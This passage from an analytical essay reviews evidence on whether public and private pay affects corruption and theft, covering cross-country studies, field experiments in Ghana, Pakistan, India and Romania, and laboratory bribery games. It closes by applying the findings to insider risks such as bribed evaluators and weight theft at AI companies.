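Le and colleagues did this for 76 countries, using 898 yearly observations from 1989 to 2010. They divided the average wage in public administration by the manufacturing wage from the same household or labour survey. Their corruption scores came from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service whose experts rate countries. On the scale they used, 0 is the least corrupt and 6 the most.

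When they assumed that pay has the same effect everywhere, the effect was small. Raising officials' pay by one manufacturing wage, which in many countries means nearly doubling it, lowered the score by about 0.3 points. They then let the effect vary with national income:

effect = −3.36 + 0.34 × ln(income per head).

At an income of $1,000 per head, the formula gives a fall of about one point. At $8,842, roughly the income of Albania or Ecuador, the fall is about 0.27 points, and above that level Le and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. They also found no significant effect among the 29 countries in their sample that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

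They suggest that corruption takes different forms in poor and rich countries. In poor countries, much of it is small bribes, which a decently paid clerk can do without. In richer countries, the deals are larger and more secret, and pay more than any realistic salary. This fits the Becker and Stigler condition, in which the pay premium needed to deter a bribe rises in proportion to the size of the bribe.

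Weihua An and Yesola Kweon (2017) followed 43 countries from 1999 to 2008 and also found a modest effect. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report An and Kweon's estimate that the average country outside the OECD would have to multiply public pay by ten to reduce corruption to OECD levels.

The choice of method can reverse the result. In the raw data of Le and colleagues, relative government pay and corruption rise together, with a correlation of 0.35. Higher relative pay appears to reduce corruption only when they compare each country with itself over time. Boris Podobnik, Vuk Vuković and Eugene Stanley reported in *PLoS ONE* in 2015 that a larger public pay advantage also went with more corruption in the European Union. Officials who can extract bribes may also be good at securing high salaries, so these correlations don't show that good pay corrupts people.

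### When public pay is unequal

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues examined whether the effect of a pay rise depends on how unequally a government pays its own staff. They used a better measure of pay than a simple average. Public employees tend to have more education than private ones, so a government can pay more on average while paying each official less than that person could earn elsewhere. The adjusted pay premium corrects for this by comparing similar workers. For each country, statisticians fit an equation to survey data on individual employees:

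ln(wage) = a + β × public + terms for age, gender, education and location.

Here "public" is 1 for a public employee and 0 for a private one, and the premium is e^β − 1. If β is 0.10, public employees earn about 10.5 per cent more than private employees of the same age, gender, education and location. The premium over the formal private sector averaged 5.6 per cent in the sample and ranged from −34.2 per cent in Peru to 50.9 per cent in Ecuador.

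Their measure of inequality is the weekly wage at the 90th percentile of public employees divided by the wage at the 10th. With 454 observations from 36 countries, they estimated how the premium affects a World Bank corruption index, rescaled so that 0 is the least corrupt and 1 the most:

effect = −0.479 + 0.087 × pay ratio.

The effect is negative when the pay ratio is below about 5.5 and positive when it is above. The table applies the formula to a ten-percentage-point rise in the premium.

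| Ratio of high to low public pay | Where the ratio occurs | Change in corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Slovakia | −0.027 |
| 4.8 | Sample average | −0.006 |
| 5.5 | Turning point | 0 |
| 9.5 | Brazil | +0.035 |
| 10.3 | Russia | +0.042 |

All of these changes are small compared with the differences between countries, whose scores range from 0.03 in Finland to 0.92 in Paraguay. At the sample average, the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

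Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues also simulated what would happen if governments doubled public wages. Albania's score would fall 30 per cent, from 0.74 to 0.52, and Brazil's would rise 35 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.88. They report these changes as 42 and 26 per cent because they divided by the final scores. The simulations go well beyond the data. Doubling wages raises the premium by roughly 100 percentage points, more than the whole gap between Peru and Ecuador, and Albania is not among the 36 countries.

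One proposed explanation for why a pay rise would increase corruption is that some corruption requires connections. A proportional rise gives the highest earners the most extra money, which helps them join the clubs and attend the parties where they meet people willing to pay bribes. Another is collusion within the office. When good performance brings a large bonus, an employee caught shirking has more to lose and can offer the supervisor a larger bribe to overlook it. Finally, experiments suggest that auditors try harder to expose highly paid officials, so a higher corruption score would partly reflect better detection rather than more bribery.

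The finding holds up in some tests but not in others. It held when Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues tried about a thousand combinations of control variables, and when they used corruption indices from the World Economic Forum and Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. But when they compared officials with all private workers, including those in informal jobs, the role of inequality was no longer significant on two of the three indices. The premium also had no significant effect on the World Bank index when they compared countries' averages.

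They also tried to rule out that corruption determines pay. This required an instrument, meaning a variable that changes public pay without directly affecting corruption. They chose the share of private employees with an employment contract, arguing that governments have to pay more when private jobs become more attractive. But better law enforcement could both increase contracts and reduce bribery. The instrument is also weak, with a test statistic of 5.87 in the main comparison, where economists usually want at least 10. The working paper's abstract cites the instrument analysis as support for the finding. The abstract of the published article, *Effects of public sector wages on corruption* (2023), repeats the finding without mentioning that analysis.

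### Inferring bribes from household spending

Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Klara Sabirianova Peter (2007) studied corruption in Ukraine by comparing households' spending with their reported income, rather than relying on opinions. People who take bribes will hide the income from a survey interviewer, but they have little reason to lie about what they spend on tomatoes or clothing. If public employees spend more than similar private employees who report the same income, they may have unreported income. *Measuring Corruption from Household Income and Consumption Micro-Data* (Sarullo, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to 57 countries.

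Suppose two similar households each spend $20,000 a year. The one with a private employee reports an income of $20,000, while the one with a public employee reports $16,000. The method treats the missing $4,000 as a possible sign of bribes. In practice, researchers fit an equation to thousands of households:

ln(spending/income) = β × public + terms for education, age, household size and so on.

A positive β means that public-sector households spend more relative to their reported income than private-sector households do, which suggests bribery. But an official with a secure job and a good pension may also spend more because he has less need to save. The Ukrainian survey was detailed enough for Gorodnichenko and Sabirianova Peter to examine innocent explanations like this one. Their results suggest that public employees who earned less than their private counterparts made up the difference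 with bribes.

Most countries' surveys contain less detail, and the international results are harder to interpret. Sarullo and colleagues found an average β of −0.104, meaning that public-sector households spent about 10 per cent less, relative to reported income, than private-sector ones. This is probably because private employees and firms hide wages from the tax authorities. The method needs a comparison group with no hidden income, but in many countries private-sector households have some. Officials could take bribes on a large scale and still look honest compared with private workers who receive much of their pay in cash.

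The gap between spending and reported income was smaller where the public pay premium was higher (coefficient −0.65). Sarullo and colleagues suggest that better pay may reduce corruption, but acknowledge that the relationship could be partly mechanical. If public employees overstate their income in a survey, the same error raises the estimated pay premium and lowers the estimated gap.

Even accurate figures could produce this pattern. In logarithms, the public–private difference in the spending-to-income ratio equals the difference in spending minus the difference in income. The published averages fit this almost exactly, since 0.022 for spending minus 0.128 for income gives −0.106. If officials save a pay rise, it will lower this difference even if they take as many bribes as before. The coefficient of −0.65 is therefore weak evidence that pay changed officials' honesty.

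Sarullo and colleagues also compared the pay premium with Transparency International's corruption index. Public employees had high premiums both in countries seen as corrupt, such as Indonesia, and in countries seen as clean, such as Canada. In Russia and China, which were also seen as corrupt, the premium was negative. Sarullo and colleagues conclude that higher public salaries do not guarantee less corruption, and that reform has to go well beyond pay.

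### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from reverse causation, in which corruption affects pay. A corrupt state may collect too little tax to pay well, or its leaders may reason that officials already earn enough from bribes. Besley and McLaren's capitulation wage is a deliberate version of the same policy. In all these cases, low pay would go with high corruption even if a pay rise changed nobody's behaviour, so comparing countries would exaggerate the benefit of paying more. Governments that raise pay in response to scandals bias the comparison the other way, making high pay look ineffective or even harmful.

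Le and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by using wages from one, two and three years earlier, and their results held. This is only partly reassuring, because corruption changes slowly. Wages from three years ago may reflect corruption at the time, which was probably close to today's level.

Perception indices can also miss changes in how often people face demands for bribes. In a Ukrainian poll that Sarullo and colleagues cite, the share of people who thought corruption was widespread fell only from 65.5 to 63 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while the share who had faced demands for a bribe fell from 36.8 to 19.4 per cent.

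The popular corruption indices largely agree about which countries are more corrupt, but they often disagree about whether a given country is improving. Le and colleagues found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.37 between three of them for changes within countries. Fixed-effects studies best control for differences between countries, but they depend entirely on those changes, which are the least reliable part of the data.

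Perceptions of corruption may also depend directly on pay. In Ukraine, Transparency International's score improved when average pay in public administration rose relative to manufacturing, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was only 0.28 with the pay premium adjusted for workers' education and other characteristics. Sarullo and colleagues had few years of data, but one possible reason is that raters assume poorly paid officials take bribes. An index built that way would show a link between pay and corruption even if none existed.

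Studies that use raw pay gaps, which ignore differences in education, may not measure the incentive in the theory at all. The adjusted premium is better, but it leaves out pensions and job security. It also compares officials' pay with what similar people earn in the private sector, whereas the theory depends on what an official could earn after being dismissed for corruption.

Enforcement and opportunity also differ between places. Rajeev Goel and Daniel Rich (1989) used American court records instead of opinions and found fewer bribery convictions in states where public employees were better paid. But Bris and colleagues point out that conviction rates for abuse of public office vary more than tenfold between states, which may reflect differences between prosecutors as much as between officials. Police officers, who have unusually good opportunities to take bribes, make up 2.6 times as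 large a share of state and local employees in the District of Columbia as in Alaska.

### From national averages to a single employer

An AI company with a few thousand highly paid staff resembles the countries where pay had the least visible effect. Evaluators and security engineers mostly work in rich countries, and a bribe for passing a dangerous model or copying its weights would be large and secret. The results of Le and colleagues may be more relevant to data labelers in poor countries.

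A national average also hides differences between groups of officials. A country's score could improve because a pay rise stopped thousands of clerks from charging small illegal fees, even if a handful of procurement officers stayed as corrupt as before. When Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues measured the premium for senior officials only, its estimated effect in a perfectly equal public sector shrank from −0.39 to −0.12. Senior officials are probably more like AI engineers than clerks are, though they do different jobs and different people try to bribe them.

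An employer also cannot use these effects to estimate the risk among its own staff, because there is no known way to convert half a point on an expert index into a change in the chance that an evaluator accepts a bribe. The average country in the sample paid officials 5.6 per cent more than similar private workers, whereas the red-teamer facing an industry-wide ban in the earlier example had a premium of 300 per cent, which is outside the range of any country's data.

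The turning point of 5.5 in the pay-inequality finding describes national public sectors, and there is no reason to expect the same figure inside a company. The highest salary Anthropic advertises for evaluators, red-teamers and security staff is about 3.5 times the lowest, which is below the turning point. However, stock would probably widen the ratio, and a company's payroll leaves out labelers who work for contractors. The explanation based on collusion is more useful. If a manager's judgement determines large bonuses or stock awards, a subordinate who has cut corners on a safety test has a reason to pay the manager to keep quiet.

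Comparing offices under one government comes closer to an employer's situation. Bris and colleagues followed 90 government departments in Hong Kong from 1974 to 2019, all under the same anti-corruption agency. Members of the public made 41,540 complaints about them, which led to 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. To allow for differences in opportunity for corruption, Bris and colleagues counted how often the agency had studied each department's procedures for weaknesses. A 10 per cent rise in a department's average salary was followed, within one to three years, by falls of 2 per cent in prosecutions, 10 to 18 per cent in convictions, and 4 to 5 per cent in the total value of bribes that officials accepted or requested.

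The relationship did not hold in the years around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. Enforcement did not change, but there were signs that the public doubted it would last. Bris and colleagues infer that pay deters corruption only when people believe the authorities will catch offenders, as the Becker and Stigler condition implies.

The Hong Kong figures are also limited because they record only corruption that came to light, and better-paid officials may be better at hiding it. Most cases also began with a complaint from a member of the public who noticed something wrong, but no member of the public would see an evaluator quietly leave out a test.

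## Pay rises and pay cuts: what happened to misconduct afterwards

A change in pay allows a better test than a comparison between countries. Researchers can study the same kind of staff before and after the change, and use similar staff whose pay did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that after a police pay rise, bribes to police rise by 30 cents while bribes to customs officers on the same road rise by 10 cents. The estimated effect of the pay rise is then a 20-cent increase. This estimate is right only if bribes to the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pay rise.

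Studies of this kind have found clearer harm from pay cuts than benefit from pay rises.

### Ghana doubles police pay

Ghana doubled the salaries of its police on 1 July 2010, partly to stop officers taking bribes at roadblocks. The police had historically been the worst-paid group in the public sector. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang) measured the effect on the road between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. An American aid project had asked truck drivers to note who stopped them, for how long and what they paid. The records cover 2,147 trucks and about 47,000 stops from 2006 to 2012. The project chose only trucks whose papers were in order, so officers had little legitimate reason to demand money. The average bribe in Ghana was just under a dollar.

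Compared with customs officers on the same road, who received no similar rise, the police spent 1.6 minutes longer pressing for a bribe at each stop, an increase of 19 per cent. The value of the bribes rose by 25 to 28 per cent, or about 25 cents a stop. Police let more trucks through without payment, 19 per cent instead of 10 per cent, but they also stopped each truck more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before.

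The Becker and Stigler condition can explain why doubling salaries did not reduce bribery. Ghana did not step up enforcement when it raised pay, and officers probably ran very little risk at each stop. If the chance of dismissal for a $1 bribe is one in 10,000, deterring it takes a premium worth about $10,000. But by this reasoning, bribes should have stayed the same instead of growing.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that the rise changed what officers thought they ought to earn. They credit the idea to a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that higher salaries had made policemen "more important" people who needed the income to match. If a rise lifts an officer's idea of fair pay by more than it lifts his salary, his salary falls further short of what he thinks is fair, and he asks for more in bribes. Relatives might also have expected more support from a better-paid officer. The data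 don't directly measure either motive.

The evidence that doubling police pay increased bribes is weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce them. Police and customs bribes were already following different trends before the reform, and customs officers took smaller bribes after July 2010, which widens the measured gap. But Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found the same pattern when they used only data from July 2009 to the end of 2011, a period in which the pre-reform trends were closer to parallel. When they added officials in Burkina Faso to the comparison, they found a 34 per cent rise in the value of bribes. They found no effect when they tested a false reform date one year earlier. If police bribes were only continuing an earlier rise, the pay increase still did not stop that rise.

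The Ghanaian figures are of little use for estimating how often AI evaluators would accept a bribe, because evaluators do not collect small bribes from strangers several times a day. The same change in expectations could still occur, since a large rise can also move an engineer into a richer social circle.

### Georgia and Singapore

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues list Georgia, Singapore, Ghana, Peru and Argentina among the countries that raised officials' pay to reduce corruption. The governments of Georgia and Singapore changed much more than pay, though people who favour high public salaries often cite both countries as successes.

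In 2004, the government that came to power after Georgia's 2003 Rose Revolution abolished the notoriously corrupt traffic police, dismissed about 16,000 officers and replaced them with a much smaller patrol force. The new officers earned roughly ten times as much as the old ones, and surveys a few years later found that hardly any Georgians were paying bribes to road police. But the government also recruited mostly new officers, trained them, sent undercover officers to test them and prosecuted those who took bribes. Drivers began paying fines at banks, which removed an easy opportunity for bribery.

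Nobody can separate the effect of pay from that of the other changes, because every patrol officer experienced them all at once. Most of the officers were also new, so comparing the old force with the new one cannot show how a pay rise would have affected the officers who were already there. High pay may still have mattered, since good applicants might not have joined such a discredited service for the old salary. Ghana raised pay with almost none of the other measures and saw no such improvement, which suggests that pay alone was not enough, though the two countries differ too much for this to settle the question.

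Singapore has linked ministers' salaries to top private-sector earnings since 1994. After a cut in 2012, the benchmark for an entry-level minister is S$1.1 million a year, including bonuses. Successive governments have defended high salaries as a way to attract capable people and keep politics honest. However, Singapore had a specialised anti-corruption bureau by 1952 and a strong anti-corruption law by 1960, and it already had a reputation for clean government before 1994. Singapore also has only one cabinet, so there is no comparison group.

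In October 2024 a court sentenced S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, to 12 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and to four counts of accepting valuable items from businessmen connected with his official work. Across all the charges, the gifts were worth about S$400,000 and included tickets to Formula 1 races, football matches and musicals, and a flight on a private jet. The main offence did not require proof that he had done anything in return, and prosecutors had dropped the more serious corruption charges against him.

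The gifts, spread over about seven years, came to less than five months of an entry-level minister's pay. In theory, a high salary should deter small inducements like these most easily, provided the official expects to be caught and realises he could lose his job for accepting them. But hospitality from a friendly businessman may not seem like a bribe to the person receiving it. The case shows that even a very high salary does not guarantee honesty, so an AI company would be unwise to exempt its best-paid staff from rules on gifts. We can't conclude from one conviction that high pay fails in general, because nobody knows how many ministers would have accepted such gifts on lower salaries.

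### Paying tax collectors by results in Pakistan

The strongest evidence on extra pay comes from a randomised experiment. For *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to test bonuses for property-tax staff. They randomly assigned the province's 482 tax areas to ordinary pay or one of three bonus schemes. Over two years, 218 areas with about 550 staff took part in the schemes, and many of these staff at least doubled their salaries.

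Collectors had plenty of opportunities for corruption. The tax on a rented home was ten times the tax on an owner-occupied one, and the tax office could not easily check whether a home was rented. An inspector could record a rented home as owner-occupied and share the saving with the landlord.

Like the rewards in Polinsky and Shavell's model, a bonus for collecting tax can raise the bribe in such a deal without preventing the deal. Suppose a landlord owes 10,000 rupees, the inspector can reduce the bill to zero, and each of them considers the risk and unpleasantness of cheating as bad as losing 2,000 rupees. Together they gain 6,000 rupees by cheating. If they split the gain equally, the landlord pays a bribe of 5,000 rupees, which compensates the inspector for the risk and unpleasantness and gives him half the gain. If the government then offers the inspector 30 per cent of what he collects,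 he gives up a bonus of 3,000 rupees by cheating. The joint gain falls to 3,000 rupees and the bribe rises to 6,500, but both men still gain by cheating and the government still receives nothing.

If cheating costs each of them 4,000 rupees instead, the bonus turns a joint gain of 2,000 rupees into a loss of 1,000, and the inspector collects the tax. In the model that Khan and colleagues use, collusion continues as long as

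r + α + β < 1,

where r is the inspector's share of the tax, and α and β are the costs of cheating to the taxpayer and the inspector for each rupee evaded. A bonus therefore stops the corrupt deals that were barely worth making and raises the price of the others.

The results fit this prediction. Revenue in the bonus areas ended up about 10 per cent higher than in the other areas. Most of the increase came from a small number of valuable properties that inspectors reassessed, apparently at close to their true value. The owners of most other properties paid no more tax. In a survey of more than 16,000 taxpayers, however, people in the bonus areas reported a going rate for bribes 594 rupees (about $6), or 32 per cent, higher than people elsewhere did. They also reported more frequent bribes.

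The schemes differed in how closely they tied pay to revenue.

| Scheme | What staff received on top of salary | Current-year revenue compared with ordinary pay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A share of the tax collected above a benchmark, 20 to 40 per cent for each three-person team | 16 per cent higher |
| Revenue plus | The same, adjusted for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments | 8 per cent higher |
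| Flexible bonus | A supplement roughly equal to salary, adjusted up or down after senior officials ranked the teams | 4 per cent higher, not distinguishable from zero |

The flexible bonus is the closest of the three to an ordinary pay rise, although a low ranking cost a team about three-quarters of a salary. It had no clear effect on revenue, but revenue is an indirect measure of honesty, since some staff may have stopped taking bribes without working any harder. Still, if large supplements had made most collectors honest, tax receipts should have risen noticeably, because the typical property in the province was undertaxed.

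### Officials with more to gain later

A wage premium relies on people's desire to protect future income, the same motive that led the Indian officials to steal less so they could keep collecting bribes. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) measured the strength of this motive through a change in the officials' illegal income while their salaries stayed the same. The paper studied India's rural employment programme, which entitles each rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year.

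Local officials recorded the days worked and could add invented ones. In one example, a labourer works ten days and the official pays him 45 rupees a day, although the legal wage is 55. The official reports 20 days at the full rate and keeps the extra 650 rupees. On 1 May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the labourers' daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, which made each invented day more profitable. Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared official records with their own survey of the supposed workers in 215 village areas, before and after the change.

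Officials reported more fictitious work on projects that paid by the day. About 30 per cent of the projects paid by output instead, at rates the state had not changed. Theft from these projects fell, both in absolute terms and compared with the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, and it fell more in villages with more daily-wage projects coming up. Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this restraint the golden goose effect. By their rough calculation, theft rose 64 per cent less than it would have after a temporary wage increase.

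Niehaus and Sukhtankar also considered whether officials stole less because they already had enough money. If so, profitable projects in the past should have reduced theft as much as profitable projects in the future. But theft was consistently lower only where future opportunities were better. Some estimates are imprecise, and Niehaus and Sukhtankar warn against relying on the exact size of the effect. Its direction supports the mechanism behind efficiency wages, and the effect appeared even among officials who often moved posts within a year and a half.

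A salary rise would probably have had almost no effect on these officials, whose illegal earnings the researchers estimate at 150 to 1,100 times their wages. Even at the lower figure, doubling the wage would increase the total value of the job by less than 1 per cent. The golden goose effect also complicates enforcement, because a lasting crackdown reduces future bribes and so gives a corrupt official less reason to protect the job.

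For an honest employer, the implication is that a permanent rise should deter more than a one-year bonus of the same annual amount.

### Wages and theft in convenience stores

Data from private firms allow comparisons between branches that do similar work under similar supervision. Chen and Sandino (2012), in *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, used two datasets on American convenience stores. They compared each store's pay with the wages of comparable employees at competing stores, which is closer to the premium in the theory than most measures of public-sector pay. They measured theft by missing stock and missing cash.

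Chen and Sandino found that stores that paid relatively more lost less to theft, after controlling for differences in staff, monitoring and the local area. The pattern of losses also suggested that employees in better-paid stores were less likely to collude in stealing stock. This is encouraging for security measures that require two people to approve an action, such as copying a sensitive file, because those measures fail when both people agree to cheat.

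The savings from reduced theft did not cover the cost of higher wages. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, Chen and Sandino calculated that paying an extra $1 an hour at one mid-sized chain would cost $16,285 a year and prevent $6,362 of theft. That amount would cover the raise for about 16,000 hours of work, or eight full-time jobs, so it probably refers to a single store. Preventing theft would recover 39 per cent of the cost, and the employer would need to recover the rest through lower staff turnover or better work.

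The study compared stores with different pay levels and did not change wages at any of them. A well-run store might pay more and also track its stock better, in ways the controls miss. Part of the difference may also be a selection effect, which raising the pay of existing staff would not produce immediately.

A company protecting model weights has more to lose than a shop, and preventing one theft could justify years of higher pay. The evidence from the stores is no basis for estimating whether higher pay would prevent such a theft, because nobody who worked there could steal anything remotely as valuable.

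### Romania cuts pay before an exam

On 7 May 2010, Romania's president announced a 25 per cent pay cut for all public employees from 1 July. In June, before the cut, about 200,000 students sat the Baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that largely determines university admission. Corruption in the exam was already common. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2014), in *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*, examined whether the announcement made it worse.

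The study compared exam results from public schools, whose staff faced a pay cut, with results from private schools, whose staff did not. Students from both sat the exam in the same rooms, so a lazy invigilator would have helped both groups to copy. But heads of public schools, unlike those of private schools, often served on exam committees and had contacts on others. Public-school students therefore had a better chance of buying help from the people who handled the papers.

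Compared with the previous three years, the average mark in written Romanian, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose 0.27 points more in public schools than in private ones, and the pass rate rose 3.3 percentage points more. Only three weeks of lessons remained, which left little time for teaching to improve, and there was no sign that invigilators were expelling fewer public-school students for cheating. The effect appeared only in counties where people reported more bribery in education. Prosecutors brought cases against 150 defendants over that year's exam, which newspapers called "the Xeroxed exam", having brought almost none over earlier exams. They accused school staff of having students' papers altered or replaced with correct answers.

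Exam marks are indirect evidence of bribes, and some checks support the result less well than others. When Borcan and colleagues allowed public schools to follow their own trend over time, the estimate for marks stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The more corrupt counties were also richer, so they may have differed in other relevant ways. The increase in prosecutions is consistent with the result for marks, though a more active prosecutor could explain part of it.

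Staff had not yet lost any pay when the exam took place. They may have been saving for the months ahead, or felt that the government had broken its agreement with them. Keeping the job had also become less valuable, which in the Becker and Stigler theory makes a bribe more attractive. The exam results fit all three explanations.

### Explaining a pay cut

A much smaller study, Greenberg's (1990) *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, helps to separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of resentment. It followed three American factories owned by one company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut wages by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of the factories and left pay unchanged at the third.

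Greenberg randomly chose which of the two factories would receive a considerate explanation of the pay cut. There, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the staff, showed them charts of the firm's finances, expressed regret and answered questions for an hour. At the other factory, a vice-president announced the cut in 15 minutes, offered no apology and left to catch a plane. Each week, headquarters staff who did not know the study's purpose counted the tools and supplies that had gone missing without a legitimate reason.

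During the ten-week pay cut, missing stock averaged 8.9 per cent at the factory with the curt announcement, 5.7 per cent at the factory with the full explanation and 3.7 per cent at the factory where pay was not cut. The three factories had similar losses before the cut and after pay returned to normal. At the factory with the curt announcement, 12 of 52 employees also resigned during the cut.

The lost pay came to only a week and a half of wages. Such a small, temporary loss barely changes the value of keeping a job, so the Becker and Stigler theory predicts little extra theft. It also predicts the same increase at both factories, since their employees lost the same share of pay. The difference in theft between the factories supports the fair-wage theory, or at least the view that resentment leads people to steal. But theft still rose somewhat at the factory where employees heard the full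 explanation, even though they did not report feeling underpaid. Either the questionnaire missed some resentment or a few people needed the money.

Greenberg had only one factory for each condition, so any unnoticed difference between the factories could have influenced the results. The explanations also differed in several ways at once, including length, sympathy and the speaker's rank. Angry workers might have destroyed or thrown away some of the missing stock rather than stealing it. The finding makes sense and fits other research on fairness, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

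### Do cuts do more harm than rises do good?

Employees may react more strongly to a pay cut than to a rise of the same size, although in the Becker and Stigler theory a dollar's change in the wage premium affects deterrence equally in either direction. Borcan and colleagues point out that people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. The fair-wage theory also predicts an asymmetry for staff who consider their pay roughly fair, because a cut gives them a grievance and they have none for a rise to remove. The benefit of a rise may also fade if people quickly get used to a higher salary, as Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang believe happened in Ghana.

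The evidence points the same way but doesn't prove it. Misconduct rose after the cuts in Romania and at Greenberg's factories, while the pay rise in Ghana and the flexible bonus in Pakistan brought no clear improvement. But these studies measured different things in different places. The rises went to staff who ran little risk of punishment, for whom extra pay should achieve least according to the theory. The cuts came with other bad news, such as lost contracts or a national austerity programme, and may have made staff fear for their jobs. A fair test would raise and lower pay by the same amount for similar staff under the same checks, and none of these studies did that. Greenberg's comes closest, because losses returned to normal once pay was restored, but this shows only that restoring pay ended the harm from a ten-week cut.

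The risk from pay cuts may matter more to AI companies than the disappointing results of pay rises, because their staff already earn high salaries and receive part of their pay in stock. If the share price halves, an engineer's expected income can fall by more than the 25 per cent that Romanian teachers faced, without anyone deciding to cut it. Managers cannot prevent every fall, but they can explain it and treat people considerately, which costs little. Greenberg's results suggest that this would reduce petty theft. We don't know whether it would also make an engineer less willing to sell model weights, since the factory workers were taking tools and supplies and had no outside buyer offering them a large sum.

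## Experiments on taking bribes and on who applies for well-paid posts

Economists test whether higher pay reduces bribe-taking by paying some randomly chosen participants more and offering everyone the same bribe. They use volunteers because few employers would allow this with their staff. The volunteers are usually students playing for small sums of real money. In one experiment, worse-paid players accepted 91 per cent of bribes and better-paid players 38 per cent. Other experiments found a small difference or none.

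These experiments test how pay affects people who already hold a post. A high salary also changes who applies, and a few studies have examined whether it attracts people who are more capable, greedier or both.

### One round of the bribery game

The standard game has a briber, an official and a victim. In the version used in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), an investor may offer a public servant a bribe. If the public servant accepts, a third player, who makes no decisions, loses money. Many experimenters avoid the word "bribe" and describe a transfer from player 1 to player 2.

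*Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption* (Abbink, 2002) used a game between a firm and an official. Each earns 36 talers, the experiment's currency, if the firm offers nothing and the official picks the honest option. The corrupt option gives the firm 20 talers more and the official 6 talers less, and it costs each of 12 bystanders 4 talers. The firm can offer the official a bribe of up to 9 talers. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, and the official receives three times the bribe. The table shows what happens with a bribe of 5 talers.

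| Outcome of the round | Firm | Official | Bystanders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest option | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Official rejects the bribe, honest option | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Official accepts, corrupt option | 49 | 45 | −48 |
| Official accepts, honest option anyway | 29 | 51 | 0 |

By cheating, the firm and the official together gain 22 talers, and the bystanders lose 48. But the official does best by taking the money and then choosing the honest option. A firm that expected this would never offer a bribe, so in theory there would be no corruption between selfish players. In practice, the same two people play together for 30 rounds, and many come to trust each other. Pairs in which the firm offered more chose the corrupt option much more often.

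Each time the official accepts a bribe, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that both players are removed from the game and lose everything they have earned in it. This penalty represents dismissal and heavy fines.

### Experiments that varied pay

Abbink ran the game with 24 pairs, mostly law and economics students, at the University of Bonn. He kept the officials' pay the same and paid the bystanders either less than the officials (the equivalent of 30 talers a round) or much more (90 talers). If people feel worse about harming someone poorer than themselves, officials should have cheated less when the bystanders were poor. They chose the corrupt option in 34 per cent of rounds with poor bystanders and 36 per cent with rich ones.

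Later papers treat this experiment as having found no effect of pay, although no official in it received a higher wage. The experiment was also small, with 12 pairs in each condition. Because some officials never cheated and others cheated almost every time, it could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points.

Van Veldhuizen (2012), in *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials’ Corruptibility*, found a much larger effect with a different comparison, between officials paid the same as the person bribing them and officials paid more. The 76 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, played 25 rounds in fixed pairs. Each time an official picked the corrupt option, a charity the participants had helped to choose lost money. The risk of disqualification was again 0.3 per cent.

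Over the whole game, low-paid officials accepted 80 per cent of the bribes they were offered and high-paid officials 44 per cent. In rounds 11 to 25, when players had learned how the game worked, the figures were 91 and 38 per cent. Bribes were about the same size in both groups in those rounds, so smaller offers do not explain the difference. Higher pay had a weaker effect on what officials then did. In the later rounds, high-paid officials picked the corrupt option 27 percentage points less often, but this difference was only marginally significant. Over all 25 rounds, the gap was 15 points and could have been due to chance.

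Two other experiments studied embezzlement, so they produced no acceptance rates. In Azfar and Nelson's (2007) *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers*, a chief executive could secretly keep public resources while a law enforcement officer tried to expose the theft. Higher pay reduced corruption, and so did making the gains harder to hide. According to van Veldhuizen, pay affected the corruptibility of the executive but not that of the officer, whose job is closer to an AI evaluator's.

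*To Serve the Community or Oneself* (Barr, Lindelow and Serneels, 2003) describes a similar game played by Ethiopian nursing students in 16 groups of eight. One player, the health worker, received between one and six valuable tiles, which represented drugs and bandages, mixed with worthless ones. She passed six tiles of her choice to the community and kept the rest. Each valuable tile was worth 60 birr to the community but 40 to her. A monitor could then pay to turn over up to four of the tiles she had kept. If any of these was valuable, she lost all her valuable tiles and could not be the health worker in the next round.

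Having more worthless tiles made a theft easier to hide. If the health worker kept two valuable tiles and the monitor turned over two, the chance of exposure was 83 per cent with four tiles left to search and 32 per cent with 12.

Tripling the health worker's wage from 20 to 60 birr cut the average number of valuable tiles she kept by 30 per cent, from 1.90 to 1.33. But monitors also checked well-paid health workers more closely, turning over 1.52 tiles on average instead of 1.04. Van Veldhuizen therefore objects that the experiment cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of monitoring. An employer might welcome both effects but could not count on closer monitoring, because an AI engineer's colleagues are usually well paid too and may see no reason to watch that engineer more closely than anyone else.

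### A banknote in an exam paper

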